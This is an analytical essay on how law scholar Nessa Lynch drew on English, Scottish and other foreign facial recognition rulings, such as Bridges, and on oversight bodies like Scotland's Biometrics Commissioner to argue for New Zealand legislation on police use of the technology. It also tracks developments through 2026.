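# Nessa Lynch's use of foreign facial recognition law in arguing for New Zealand rules

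## Why Lynch looked abroad, and what New Zealand law lacked

Facial recognition technology is software that turns an image of a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Border agencies use it to check passports, police forces use it to identify suspects, and some shops use it to spot people on a list of shoplifters. Nessa Lynch, a law scholar formerly at Victoria University of Wellington and now at University College Cork in Ireland, has argued since 2019 that New Zealand needs specific rules for the state's use of it. New Zealand has few test cases of its own because its police do not scan crowds in real time, the most contentious use. Much of her argument therefore rests on what happened in England and Wales, Scotland, Australia, the United States and the European Union.

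### The works, and who paid for them

Lynch's longest work on the subject is *Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand* (2020), written with Liz Campbell, a professor of criminal law at Monash University in Melbourne; Joe Purshouse, then at the University of East Anglia; and Marcin Betkier, a data privacy specialist at Wellington. The Law Foundation, which funds legal research in New Zealand, funded the work. The four made 15 recommendations. Some concern privacy law in general, such as a new legal category for biometric information (bodily measurements that can identify a person) and a code of practice for handling it. Others concern the police: a moratorium on live use, a review of the face images that police keep, a threshold that officers must meet before comparing faces in the police image system, and consultation on legislation. They also wanted a biometrics commissioner or some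 other overseer.

New Zealand Police then commissioned their own review, Lynch and Chen's *Facial Recognition Technology*, which appeared in late 2021. Andrew Chen was a computer vision researcher at the University of Auckland. Police gave the two reviewers access to staff and documents, and let interviewees check the draft for accuracy. Both reviewers declared outside roles, including Lynch's as interim chair of the government's Data Ethics Advisory Group. They found no evidence that Police were using live facial recognition or formally planning to. The first of their ten recommendations was that Police continue to pause live facial recognition.

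Police accepted all ten recommendations, as they announced in *Police release findings from independent expert review of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). The ten headings cover governance, transparency, guidelines and culture inside the police. Unlike the 15 of the year before, they include no call for an Act of Parliament, as would be expected in advice to an agency that cannot pass laws. The acceptance was therefore only a partial win for Lynch's position, because Police could agree to everything without taking a position on legislation.

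In a 2022 essay, "Beyond the ban", and two 2024 works, Lynch returned to the question of what form regulation should take. The 2024 works are "Facial Recognition Technology in Policing and Security", an article in the journal *Laws*, and *Principled Regulation of Facial Recognition Technology*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume. In the chapter, she and Campbell favour specific legislation with a code of conduct attached, which would prohibit or restrict unacceptable uses and leave less hazardous ones available.

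### How the software works, and where the risk lies

The software finds a face in an image, then scales, rotates and aligns it so that it can be compared with other pictures. It extracts a set of features, most of them too complex to describe in words, which form a template. It then measures how closely the template resembles others in a database and signals a match when the resemblance passes a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more of the people the operator is looking for, but also more strangers who look like them.

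Verification compares one face with one stored image, as when an airport SmartGate checks a traveller's face against their passport. Identification compares one face with many. In retrospective facial recognition, police can run an identification search after the event, on stored footage or a photograph. In live facial recognition, they can compare everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of wanted faces in real time.

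Live facial recognition carries more risk than a SmartGate partly because it makes far more comparisons. A SmartGate makes one per traveller. If 10,000 people walk past a live camera with a watchlist of 500 faces, the system makes five million comparisons, and software that errs once in a million will wrongly flag someone about five times. The traveller at the gate also knows about the check and has a passport to hand, while the passer-by may never learn that a check took place.

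Lynch and Chen also distinguish software that speeds up work officers already do from software that gives them a new ability. Searching hours of footage for one suspect is the first kind. Officers could in theory watch every camera in a city and write down everyone's movements, but no force could afford it, so automating that task gives police a new power. Most of what Lynch and Chen found at Police in 2021 sped up existing work, and they rated the current and imminent uses as relatively low risk: unlocking phones, analysing lawfully acquired footage in limited situations, and matching identities in a police image system due to enter service soon.

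Retrospective use can also be high-risk. The reviewers' example of a high-risk use that Police had tried was Clearview AI, which is retrospective because an officer uploads a still picture to search. The database made it risky. Lynch and Campbell allow for this in their 2024 list of relevant factors, which includes who operates the system and for what purpose, whether anyone independent authorises or oversees it, whether the person consented, and whether the benefit is proportionate to the intrusion.

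### The gap in the statute book

New Zealand has legislation on the DNA and fingerprints that police take from suspects. When Lynch and colleagues compared faces with these other biometrics, they found no legislation that specifically covered the collection, use and storage of facial images. A face is at least as revealing of identity, and a camera can capture it from a distance without the person knowing.

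This is too sweeping as a description of the whole state, and the same report contains counter-examples. The Electronic Identity Verification Act 2012 lets officials use facial recognition software to compare an applicant's photograph with others before issuing a government login. The Immigration Act 2009 provides for photographs of visa applicants. Parliament had therefore legislated for people who apply to the state for something, but had left a gap in policing. The 2024 chapter's wording, "largely unregulated", is more accurate.

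General law applied to the police. The Privacy Act governs personal information and the Search and Surveillance Act 2012 governs searches, but it was unclear how either applied to facial recognition. Lynch and Chen thought that pointing a face-matching camera at a public place without a warrant might count as a "search", and they told Police to get a legal opinion before deciding to use one.

The standard example is the New Zealand Police test of Clearview AI, an American company with a searchable database of face images copied from social media and other websites. The database held about three billion images in 2020. In January of that year, members of a police unit for high-tech crime asked the company if they could test the product. Lynch and colleagues reconstructed the rest from press reports and an official information request. The unit had no clearance from senior management and did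 not consult the Privacy Commissioner. Its members uploaded pictures of police staff and of suspects, including wanted people who, in the police's description, looked Māori or Polynesian, and some "Irish roof contractors". They got one successful match. Police concluded that the system did not work well. Lynch and colleagues suggested another reason for the result, that the database held few New Zealanders, in which case a competitor with more local pictures could succeed.

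The trial may not prove that New Zealand needed a new Act, since a firmer chain of command might have stopped it, and Police did tighten their internal procedures afterwards. Still, with no statute on facial images, a single unit could decide to search three billion of them. The trial became public because journalists at RNZ, the public broadcaster, investigated. Amos, in *Our place in the face race*, an article for the Police Association, recalls that it ended quickly.

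### Reasons for looking abroad

The American legal scholar Frank Pasquale distinguishes two waves of work on algorithms. Researchers in the first wave try to improve existing systems. Those in the second ask whether the systems should be used at all and, if so, who should govern them. Lynch and colleagues placed their 2020 work in the second wave, and their recommendations imply questions to ask about any foreign jurisdiction. Did lawmakers ban facial recognition, suspend it, leave it alone or pass a specific law? Did they write rules for faces or adapt general privacy law? Who oversees the police, and with what powers?

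Lynch and Chen observed that comparable jurisdictions were further ahead with live facial recognition, and that some had deployed it before they had clear rules. Courts, legislatures, activists and technology companies then pushed back, which gave Lynch foreign examples to draw on. The one she returns to most often is the Court of Appeal's ruling against South Wales Police in the Bridges case. Lynch and Chen wrote that New Zealand Police had a chance to avoid errors made elsewhere.

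The team was also well placed to make the comparison. Campbell sat on the ethics group that advises the British Home Office on biometrics, and Purshouse had published on police surveillance in Europe. In October 2019 the team held a workshop in Wellington and brought in Clare Garvie, of Georgetown University's privacy centre in Washington, and Rachel Dixon, the deputy commissioner for privacy and data protection in the Australian state of Victoria.

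Comparison with "comparable" countries is attractive because a rule from a similar legal system is easier to transplant, but the foreign evidence was biased towards legal problems. Few results had been measured by 2021, and Lynch and Chen found very little evidence on whether live facial recognition worked or was worth its cost. The early comparisons could therefore show how a deployment goes wrong in law much better than they could show what a country gives up by not deploying. The reviewers put the burden on the proposer, who must first identify a clear problem to be solved. Lynch later took a similar position in Sweetland's *Dr Nessa Lynch*, an interview for the trade publication *Policing Insight*, where she called live facial recognition "a choice, not a zero-sum game" and said that there may be other ways of getting the same results.

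### What other countries could not supply

Some of what a New Zealand law would need has no foreign model. English judgments and American city ordinances have no counterpart to the Treaty of Waitangi (Te Tiriti) or to Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about Māori. Te Tiriti, an 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, underlies the state's duties to Māori as a partner, and Māori data sovereignty extends that thinking to databases. Lynch and Chen made a separate recommendation on Te Tiriti, and Police promised in reply to consult and "codesign" with Māori academics and community representatives.

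Accuracy figures from abroad are also an unreliable guide to New Zealand. The United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 commercial algorithms and found that many performed differently across demographic groups, and that where an algorithm was developed could matter. Lynch and Chen searched for studies on Māori and Pasifika faces and found none. The closest evidence was a 2019 test by New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, in which the software more often failed to recognise genuine users with medium skin tones. Chen, who by 2024 was working for Police as a technology adviser, has since cited newer American data as showing no meaningful bias between ethnicities, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition policy for New Zealand police outlines acceptable use*. That may well be right for the groups in those tests, but it does not replace the studies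 of Māori and Pasifika faces that he and Lynch found to be missing in 2021.

Better software would not resolve the concern. Māori are over-represented in police databases, so even a system that made no mistakes would pick out Māori more often than other people. Lynch and Chen expected the harm to shift from error towards over-surveillance as the technology improved.

In the committee report published with New Zealand Parliament's *Policing Amendment Bill* (2026), Green Party members recount RNZ's 2020 finding that police had been stopping and photographing young Māori in the Wairarapa district who were doing nothing illegal. A joint inquiry by the Independent Police Conduct Authority and the Privacy Commissioner found in 2022 that officers routinely took and kept photographs unlawfully. The Commissioner had already ordered Police to delete such pictures. In 2026, Police had still not fully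 complied with that part of the order because their systems could not find all the pictures.

### New Zealand at the end of 2026

Police have kept to their 2021 position on live use, with one exception. That position ruled out any live deployment and promised public consultation before a change. The first formal policy, New Zealand Police's *Police use of facial recognition technology* (2024), kept the pause but allowed an officer of Superintendent rank or above to authorise a one-off live use where there is an immediate risk to life. Police issued a newer version, *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, in October 2025. Police also make modest use of retrospective searching. They told RNZ (2024) that they had run 89 retrospective searches in their main biometric system between March 2022 and September 2024. Lynch and other researchers have found New Zealand Police cautious compared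 with other forces, especially American ones, as RNZ noted in *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy*. But this caution rests on a policy that Police wrote and can change, and under the 2024 version they audited their own use.

Two of the 2020 recommendations were for a code of practice and a biometrics commissioner. The Biometric Processing Privacy Code has been in force since 3 November 2025. There is less evidence of a commissioner. When the Justice Committee listed the bodies that a future reviewer of police recording powers must consult, it named Police, the Independent Police Conduct Authority and the Privacy Commissioner, but not a biometrics commissioner.

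Those recording powers are the largest change. In *Tamiefuna v R* (2025) the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search and breached the Bill of Rights Act when they took photographs to gather intelligence. The ruling supports Lynch and Chen's caution of 2021 and arguably goes further, since the case concerned ordinary photography with no face-matching. The government responded with a bill, which the New Zealand Parliament lists as the Policing Amendment Act 2026, with royal assent on 24 September.

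The Policing Amendment Bill, as reported by the Justice Committee in July, would let police record anything visible from a public place for purposes that include "an intelligence purpose". The officer need only consider that the information will or may support some police function. Continuous recording solely for intelligence must also be reasonable, as must its length. The powers were to start six months after assent, which would be 24 March 2027, with an independent review after three years. In *The Policing Amendment Bill Proposed changes 2026* (2026), Police maintained that the bill created no new powers. The committee, whose majority supported the bill, wrote that it went further than people had understood the law to be before the judgment. The committee is more convincing on this point because the admission did not help the case for its own recommendation.

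The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, opposed this part of the bill. If it had to pass, he wanted binding standards on how long police keep the images, what else they use them for and when they destroy them. The committee "seriously considered" a power to set such standards by regulation, but decided against it after Police warned of a delay of at least two years. It added a clause confirming that the Privacy Act's principles on collection apply.

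The omission of rules on secondary use may matter most for facial recognition. The recording clauses contain no rule on comparing faces. Police policy in 2024 limited facial recognition to images that police had obtained lawfully, and the new powers allow more images to qualify. A street photograph that was unlawful after *Tamiefuna* could become lawful, and so meet that requirement for a face search. Lynch had asked for a statute limiting both the collection and the comparison of images. Parliament has now legislated on collection, mostly to permit it, and has left comparison to the Privacy Act, the new code and the police manual.

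## England and Wales: the Bridges judgment and the case for legislation

England and Wales once governed live facial recognition through a general data protection law, a code of practice and the police's own policies, much as New Zealand now governs the comparison of faces. The Court of Appeal found this framework too loose in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Lynch and colleagues, who describe the case as the first legal challenge to facial recognition in the United Kingdom, used it to warn against deploying the technology before writing rules for it. But the court did not call for an Act of Parliament, so Bridges fits awkwardly with Lynch's argument for a statute.

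### The cameras in Cardiff

South Wales Police ran the national trials of facial recognition with a £2.6 million government grant. Its live system, AFR Locate, used cameras on vans and poles and could scan 50 faces a second. Officers deployed it at large public events about 50 times from May 2017 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, almost all of them belonging to people of no interest to the police.

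Officers drew up a watchlist for each deployment, mostly from custody photographs. The Court of Appeal said these lists contained between 400 and 800 people. They included suspects, escapees, missing persons, people wanted on warrants and people "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. When the software signalled a match, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The system deleted unmatched faces immediately and matched ones within 24 hours. The force kept the names of matched people, and the ordinary camera footage, for 31 days.

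Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, complained about two police deployments of facial recognition. On 21 December 2017 police parked a van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street, from 8am to 4pm. Their three watchlists covered one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The system produced ten alerts, two of them wrong, and officers made two arrests. On 27 March 2018 police pointed cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition, where Bridges was protesting. The system correctly identified one woman, who had been convicted of making a false bomb report at the previous year's event. Officers took no action against her.

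Because the system deleted unmatched faces, the force could not check whether it had scanned Bridges. It accepted his account so that the courts could rule on the technology.

### Why Bridges lost, then won

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and British courts enforce it under the Human Rights Act 1998. Police may interfere with the right only "in accordance with the law" and in proportion to a legitimate aim. In *R -v- The Chief Constable of South Wales Police and others* (2019), Lord Justice Haddon-Cave and Mr Justice Swift dismissed a High Court challenge to the force's use of facial recognition. They agreed that scanning a face interferes with private life even if the system discards the template moments later. But they held that the police had a common law power to use the technology, and that data protection law, the Home Secretary's Surveillance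 Camera Code and the force's policies controlled that use well enough.

The Court of Appeal disagreed about the controls. A rule counts as "law" under Article 8 only if people can find it and foresee its effects, and if it does not leave officials so much discretion that its scope depends on their will. The judges also accepted that more intrusive measures need more precise rules. They considered live facial recognition more intrusive than noting down what a protester does in public, but less intrusive than keeping the DNA of unconvicted people. They refused to treat it like ordinary photography because police were using a new, automated technique to process sensitive data about huge numbers of people.

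By that standard, the rules failed on who could go on a watchlist and where police could use the cameras. One of the force's documents allowed for "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone. A later document left that category out, although the watchlists had included such people. On location, the force had only described its past practice, which ranged from music and sports events to indoor arenas. Officers did not need grounds for thinking that anyone on the watchlist would be at the chosen location. The judges thought that properly defining who could be on the watchlist might settle the location too, since police would go where they expected to find those people.

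The data protection impact assessment failed as a result. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires a force to assess the risks to people's rights and plan how to reduce them. South Wales Police mentioned Article 8 in its assessment but assumed it was complying, so it never dealt with the risks created by excessive discretion. Bridges lost a related complaint about another policy document. Both deployments predated the 2018 Act, and the force had since revised the document in line with new guidance.

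He won separately on the public sector equality duty, under which a public body must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal found that the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was. A police witness had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and reported that about 98% of both the true and the false matches were "white north European". These figures could not show whether the software was biased, because nobody knew the ethnic make-up of the crowds scanned. The manufacturer would not release its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges thought that understandable, but held that the police could not delegate their duty. They also held that having an officer check each match was not enough, since people also misidentify strangers.

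Bridges lost on proportionality. He argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that his complaint concerned only his own treatment on two occasions, and that a negligible effect does not gain weight because other people experience it too: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment, in which the judges treated the number of people scanned as a reason to demand more precise rules. They did accept that a court might count everyone affected when the challenge is to a general policy. They also did not need to decide the point, because they had already found the use unlawful. Lynch and colleagues report only that the court held the force's use proportionate, which suggests a broader ruling than the judges gave.

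The remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, in wording that the force itself had proposed.

### A pyrrhic victory, mostly

Lynch and colleagues called the Bridges result "a pyrrhic victory for civil libertarians" because a force could cure the defect with "some tweaks to policy" on watchlists and locations. They found it telling that South Wales Police did not appeal. Campbell and Purshouse had suggested in 2019 that the courts might find live facial recognition unlawful because no domestic law authorised it. The court did find its use unlawful, but because of faults in the policies rather than the lack of an Act.

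Calling the victory "Pyrrhic" is fair for the ruling on discretion but understates the importance of the ruling on equality, because a police force cannot meet its equality duty by redrafting a document. Someone has to test the software, and a supplier's trade secrets don't excuse a failure to test it.

The verdict does not appear in the summary of foreign lessons that Lynch and Chen gave New Zealand Police a year later. The omission makes sense for a police readership, because a force can satisfy the judgment by improving its policies and can use it as a checklist, even though that is bad news for campaigners.

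Several bodies in Britain gave advice. The Biometrics Commissioner oversaw police use of DNA and fingerprints but not of faces. The Forensic Science Regulator and the Home Office's ethics group had no statutory basis. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner could not enforce the code he promoted, although the Information Commissioner had enforcement powers under data protection law. Lynch and colleagues judged this arrangement "not necessarily one to replicate". They also thought things would have looked rather different if police had followed these bodies' guidance before starting the trials. On that view the advice was sound but lacked force. A person could not bring a complaint based on the guidance, and courts would not exclude evidence because police had breached it.

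### From the Commons committee to New Zealand

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, rather than the courts, called for a moratorium on facial recognition. In July 2019 it repeated its view that police should not deploy the technology until they had resolved doubts about its effectiveness and bias, and it wanted the moratorium to last until there was a legislative framework and a system of oversight and evaluation. Lynch and colleagues endorsed this, called it relevant to New Zealand and made a moratorium their ninth recommendation. To support their tenth, on legislation, they cited Paul Wiles, then Biometrics Commissioner, who had criticised police use of the technology even though it fell outside his remit.

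The committee called for a moratorium because of gaps in the evidence, before either Bridges judgment was issued. The equality ruling later exposed one of those gaps.

The pause that Lynch and Chen advised in 2021 was weaker than the committee's moratorium. Both would stop live use immediately, but police could end the pause themselves after taking advice and consulting, while the moratorium would last until legislation and an oversight system were in place.

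### Does the law require a statute?

English law has not so far required statutory authorisation for police use of facial recognition. Lynch and colleagues correctly noted that the Court of Appeal did not think it necessary, but nobody in the appeal argued that it was. The 2019 judges had found a common law power to deploy the system, and by 2020 Bridges accepted this. The appeal judges added that published local policies can count as law, and declined to say whether the missing rules belonged in a national code or in each force's own policies.

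Lynch and Campbell nevertheless argued for specific legislation in their 2024 chapter, and the 2020 report contains several reasons for it. Individuals could not enforce British guidance, and facial images had no statutory rules like those for DNA and fingerprints. Lynch and colleagues feared that, without a specific law, police would be drawn to new technology, push the boundaries of what the law permits and wait for a reaction. They wanted New Zealand to deal with the risks before any harm occurred.

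The South Wales trial is good evidence for the argument about timing. The force had been scanning crowds for more than three years when it lost in court, and it lost only because a campaigner with legal backing happened to be nearby. A court can rule only on the deployment in front of it, as the Court of Appeal stressed when it refused to consider what would happen if police linked the system to the country's whole camera network. Parliament can consider such a network before anyone builds it. But this is an argument about good government, and a New Zealand minister could accept everything in Bridges and still prefer a well-written police policy.

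### Could a New Zealander bring the same case?

Lynch and colleagues also gave a reason for legislating that is specific to New Zealand. They wrote that the country's system does not offer the pathways Bridges used, and that a complaint to the Human Rights Review Tribunal is a relatively weak protection.

This goes too far as a claim about access to the courts. New Zealanders can ask the High Court to review police decisions, and since *Baigent's Case* in 1994 the courts have been able to award compensation for breaches of the Bill of Rights Act. But someone bringing a case like Bridges's in New Zealand would lack most of the law on which he won. The Bill of Rights Act contains no general right to private life, and New Zealand has no close counterpart to the British equality duty.

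The best substitute is probably the right against unreasonable search. Lynch and Chen suggested that live use might be a "search" because such a camera can do much more than ordinary CCTV. The Court of Appeal relied on a similar distinction when it refused to equate the technology with photography. The argument has become stronger since the Supreme Court's decision in *Tamiefuna*, although Parliament's new recording powers may help Police justify taking the picture, if not the comparison.

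Bringing a challenge would still be difficult in practice. *Tamiefuna* arose from a prosecution, where a defendant has evidence to object to. Someone whose face is scanned but not stored has no such evidence and may never learn of the scan. Bridges had no proof that he had been scanned either, but his case could proceed because South Wales Police did not contest the point, as another force might. So the claim of Lynch and colleagues holds in a weaker form. A New Zealander could probably get to court, but would have less law to rely on and might be unable to prove that the scan happened.

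### The Metropolitan Police and the Thompson case

English police responded to the Bridges judgment with guidance and policy, as Lynch and colleagues had foreseen. In 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on live facial recognition that covered watchlists and locations. The Metropolitan Police in London wrote its own policy, which was later challenged. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) calls this the second major challenge to police use of the technology.

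Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, set out how the case began. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the facial recognition system matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him. The officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The 2019 judges had relied on an officer's check as an important failsafe, but here the officers' doubts did not end the stop.

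Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The force, which had already decided to review its policy, conceded that parts of it were unclear and published a new one in September 2024. It also settled the original claim and paid Thompson. The claimants then challenged the new policy, arguing from a mathematician's evidence that officers could still choose almost any busy place in London for facial recognition.

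According to the legal news site Local Government Lawyer, the judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026, holding that the policy does not give officers unlawfully broad discretion over when, where and against whom they use the cameras. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported the same day that an appeal would follow.

The ruling matches the "pyrrhic victory" prediction almost exactly, because a force published a more detailed policy and won. But Holgate and Farbey recorded that the claimants accepted police powers to use the technology and did not argue that its use was disproportionate. Page observes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The courts did not rule in either Bridges or Thompson on whether the results justify scanning a city's crowds week after week.

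### Expansion first, legislation later

Police use of live facial recognition has grown since the Cardiff deployments challenged in *Bridges*. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) cites 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025 as proof of the technology's value. The government has since spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans.

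The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also reports 173 arrests from fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026, and a 10.5% fall in crime there against the previous year. Lynch and Chen had less evidence than this in 2021. The arrests are solid evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the announcement includes no comparison with similar areas without cameras.

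The same announcement, of 4 November 2026, contains the government's plan for a statute. Police would have to use the technology proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, only where officers believe that wanted people could be present. This addresses the gap over location that the Court of Appeal identified in Bridges, but the bar is lower than in the court's example, which was a place where police have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *will* be. Independent testing for bias would become compulsory. A new watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules, and a statutory code would set standards for every force. In the fuller response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), ministers propose that one body take over and expand the existing oversight roles.

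Lynch and colleagues wanted much of this for New Zealand in 2020, and the plan for a single body supports their doubts about the British arrangement. The timing also helps their case for a statute. Ministers announced the plan six months after the police had won in court, so no judge was forcing them to legislate. They said that the existing rules form a "patchwork" and that the public wants stronger safeguards. Liberty, the civil liberties organisation that backed Bridges, welcomed the commitment to a dedicated framework.

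One drawback of a British Act is that it may move the debate from whether anyone should use facial recognition to what the rules should be. Lynch and colleagues observed that Microsoft's call for regulation had this effect. The Home Office wants the framework to give police specific powers and to support the adoption of new surveillance tools. Because the government never imposed the moratorium that the Commons committee sought, Parliament will be legislating for a practice that is already routine.

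The government announced facial recognition legislation in the King's Speech in May 2026, and the Home Secretary later came under pressure over the delay, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. On 17 November, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, was still waiting for ministers to lay the Police Reform Bill before Parliament, according to his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He supported the plan but asked how it would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had also observed recent deployments and found that practice varied between forces, six years after the Court of Appeal suggested that consistent policies would be prudent.

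## Scotland's Biometrics Commissioner and Australia's unfinished rules

Lynch and colleagues advised New Zealand not to copy the British bodies that share oversight of police biometrics. They preferred Scotland, which had legislated in 2020 for a single commissioner covering faces as well as DNA and fingerprints. Lynch and Campbell still recommended that office as a model in 2024. But the first Scottish Commissioner, Brian Plastow, now wants an Act of Parliament to govern live facial recognition and regards his own code as second best. Lynch and her co-authors use Australia mostly as a warning, because its governments agreed to share face images nationally before they had a law for it, and its police tried Clearview AI and at first denied it.

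### The powers of the Scottish Commissioner

The *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020* defines biometric data as "information about an individual's physical, biological, physiological or behavioural characteristics" that could establish the person's identity, alone or combined with other information. Photographs and other recordings of the body can count, so the definition covers a custody photograph as well as the template that software makes from it.

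The Commissioner's job is to support and promote "lawful, effective and ethical practices" in handling this data at three bodies: Police Scotland, the national force; the Scottish Police Authority, which oversees it; and the office that investigates complaints against the police. The Commissioner reviews law, policy and practice, informs the public about police powers and how to challenge them, and writes a code of practice and monitors its effects. The Scottish Parliament nominates the Commissioner for a single term of up to eight years, and can dismiss them only if two thirds of its members vote to do so.

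All three bodies must follow the code. A breach alone does not give anyone grounds to sue, but courts must take the code into account where relevant. People can complain to the Commissioner about the handling of their own data. If the Commissioner finds a breach, they must publish a report on it, unless it is minor, and may issue a compliance notice telling the police what to do and by when. If the police ignore the notice without a reasonable excuse, the Commissioner can report them to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, which can order them to comply or treat the matter as contempt. The same applies if they withhold information the Commissioner has demanded.

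These powers are stronger than those the advisory bodies in England and Wales had at the time of Bridges, but they mostly apply after the police have acted. The police do not need the Commissioner's permission to deploy a new system, and the Commissioner cannot fine them.

Lynch and colleagues described the Commissioner's reviewing, public information and code-writing functions, but left out compliance notices and the role of the Court of Session. Both their report and the 2024 chapter mistakenly cite section 23 of the Act for the definition of biometric data, which is in section 34. Section 23 creates the compliance notice, which is arguably the best reason for choosing Scotland as a model.

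### Two recommendations for New Zealand

New Zealand's Privacy Act gave all personal information the same level of protection. In Recommendation 1 of the 2020 report, Lynch and colleagues proposed a special category for biometric information, with stricter procedures and better security, as in European data protection law. The recommendation takes its wording from Scotland, and they offered the Scottish definition as a way of deciding what belongs in the category.

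The Scottish definition was written to set the limits of one official's remit over the police. Breadth is useful there, since the remit should cover a photo of a teenager that an officer takes on a phone. In a privacy statute that binds every business and agency, the same words would make a school class photo specially sensitive, because somebody could use it to identify a child. New Zealand would probably need a narrower definition for Recommendation 1 than for a police overseer.

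Recommendation 3 is headed "Establish a Biometrics Commissioner or other oversight mechanism", but in the text Lynch and colleagues ask only for "consideration" of the role. They had support from New Zealand's Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform. In its 2020 report on DNA, the Law Commission had recommended that the government consider whether oversight of biometrics and forensic science was adequate.

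They changed the Scottish role so that the commissioner would cover all state agencies and might also oversee Māori data sovereignty and the working of the Treaty partnership. The office could sit within the Privacy Commissioner's. It could also check that Police delete photographs of people who are not convicted, a statutory duty that nobody independent was supervising. It could decide which images Police may search, which mattered because the police image system appeared to include photographs from firearms licences, which people had supplied for a purpose unrelated to any crime.

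The wider remit suits New Zealand, where the Immigration Act and the electronic identity law already allow officials outside the police to use face images. But the proposal is largely untested, because no Scottish commissioner has had that remit.

### A short track record

Lynch and colleagues recommended the office of the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner before it began work. They wrote in November 2020 that Scotland had "established a Code of Practice", but Plastow became commissioner in 2021, and the commissioner's *Code of Practice* took effect in November 2022.

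Biometric Update (2025) reported that Plastow had found no breaches of the code in its first three years. He had received four complaints so far in 2025, two of which had nothing to do with biometrics or the code. This may mean that the police behave well, or that few people know when the police have mishandled their data. Plastow also has only three staff.

His reviews have produced useful evidence. Plastow's letter to members of the Scottish Parliament, *Criminal Justice Committee* (Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, 2026), describes a joint review with the police inspectorate of retrospective searches in the UK's Police National Database. About 98% of Police Scotland's searches in 2024/25 returned no potential match, mainly because the police had no earlier custody picture of the person. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests showing that the database's software was biased against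 women, young people and people with black or brown skin, with Black women the most likely to be misidentified. Police Scotland immediately suspended its searches, the only British force to do so. Plastow rightly praised this as ethical leadership, but an assistant chief constable made the decision without a compliance notice requiring it.

### Did Scotland have a moratorium?

Police Scotland's ten-year strategy of 2017 included a proposal to use facial recognition. The Scottish Parliament's Justice Sub-Committee on Policing examined the idea and opposed it in February 2020. In a passage quoted by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the sub-committee found "no justifiable basis for Police Scotland to invest in this technology". It considered live facial recognition to be known to discriminate against women and people from ethnic minorities. It wanted a robust and transparent assessment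 of the technology's necessity and accuracy before any decision to introduce it, and thought its use would depart radically from policing by consent, the principle that police authority depends on public approval.

Police Scotland replied in April that it did not use live facial recognition and had no current plans to. It promised to have safeguards in place before using it and agreed that it should fully understand the effects first.

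Lynch and colleagues called the result a moratorium and listed it with the American bans. The chapter *Principled Regulation of Facial Recognition Technology* keeps that word but moves Scotland to a section on self-governance, beside New Zealand Police. A moratorium is a formal suspension with conditions for ending it. Self-governance is the right description because Police Scotland had no live system to suspend, the sub-committee could not bind the force, and the force would judge for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. This makes Scotland a weaker precedent for Recommendation 9, the proposed moratorium in New Zealand, since its arrangement was closer to the pause that New Zealand Police later agreed to.

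Events in 2025 support the later classification. On 21 August, Police Scotland's chief officers told the Scottish Police Authority that they had decided to move ahead with future use of live facial recognition, as recorded in the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Police Scotland confirms intentions on future use of Live Facial Recognition* (2025). The decision required no vote or change in the law.

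Police Scotland has not yet adopted the technology. In February 2026 the Scottish Police Authority estimated that a business case and a final decision could take another 18 to 24 months. *Live facial recognition under 'active consideration' for football disorder* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported in October that Chief Constable Jo Farrell had made a case to the justice secretary for using the technology against football violence. The force planned a demonstration for November that would not involve the public.

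The sub-committee's objection about consent may also be weaker than it was. In a 2026 survey that Plastow cites, 65% of Scots agreed that police should use technology to identify wanted people by their faces in public places, and 22% disagreed. But the question did not mention the other people whose faces the cameras would scan. Plastow notes in his letter that the Metropolitan Police scanned about 1,900 faces for every arrest.

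### The Commissioner asks for a statute

Plastow supports live facial recognition in principle. In June 2025 he backed its future use by Police Scotland, mainly to protect women and children from male violence, and that October he endorsed primary legislation. In the letter of March 2026 he called an Act the "gold standard" and his own code the "silver standard". He warned that without an Act, live facial recognition would bring more complaints than his office could handle.

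The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner then wrote to the new justice secretary, Neil Gray. In *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) in UK Policing* (2026), the Commissioner accused England and Wales of putting "the cart before the horse" by funding the technology before legislating for it, and asked Scottish ministers to legislate before funding it. Gray replied that it would be "premature" to commit to legislation, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach*. The government says deployment is an operational matter for the Chief Constable, within data protection law, human rights law and the code.

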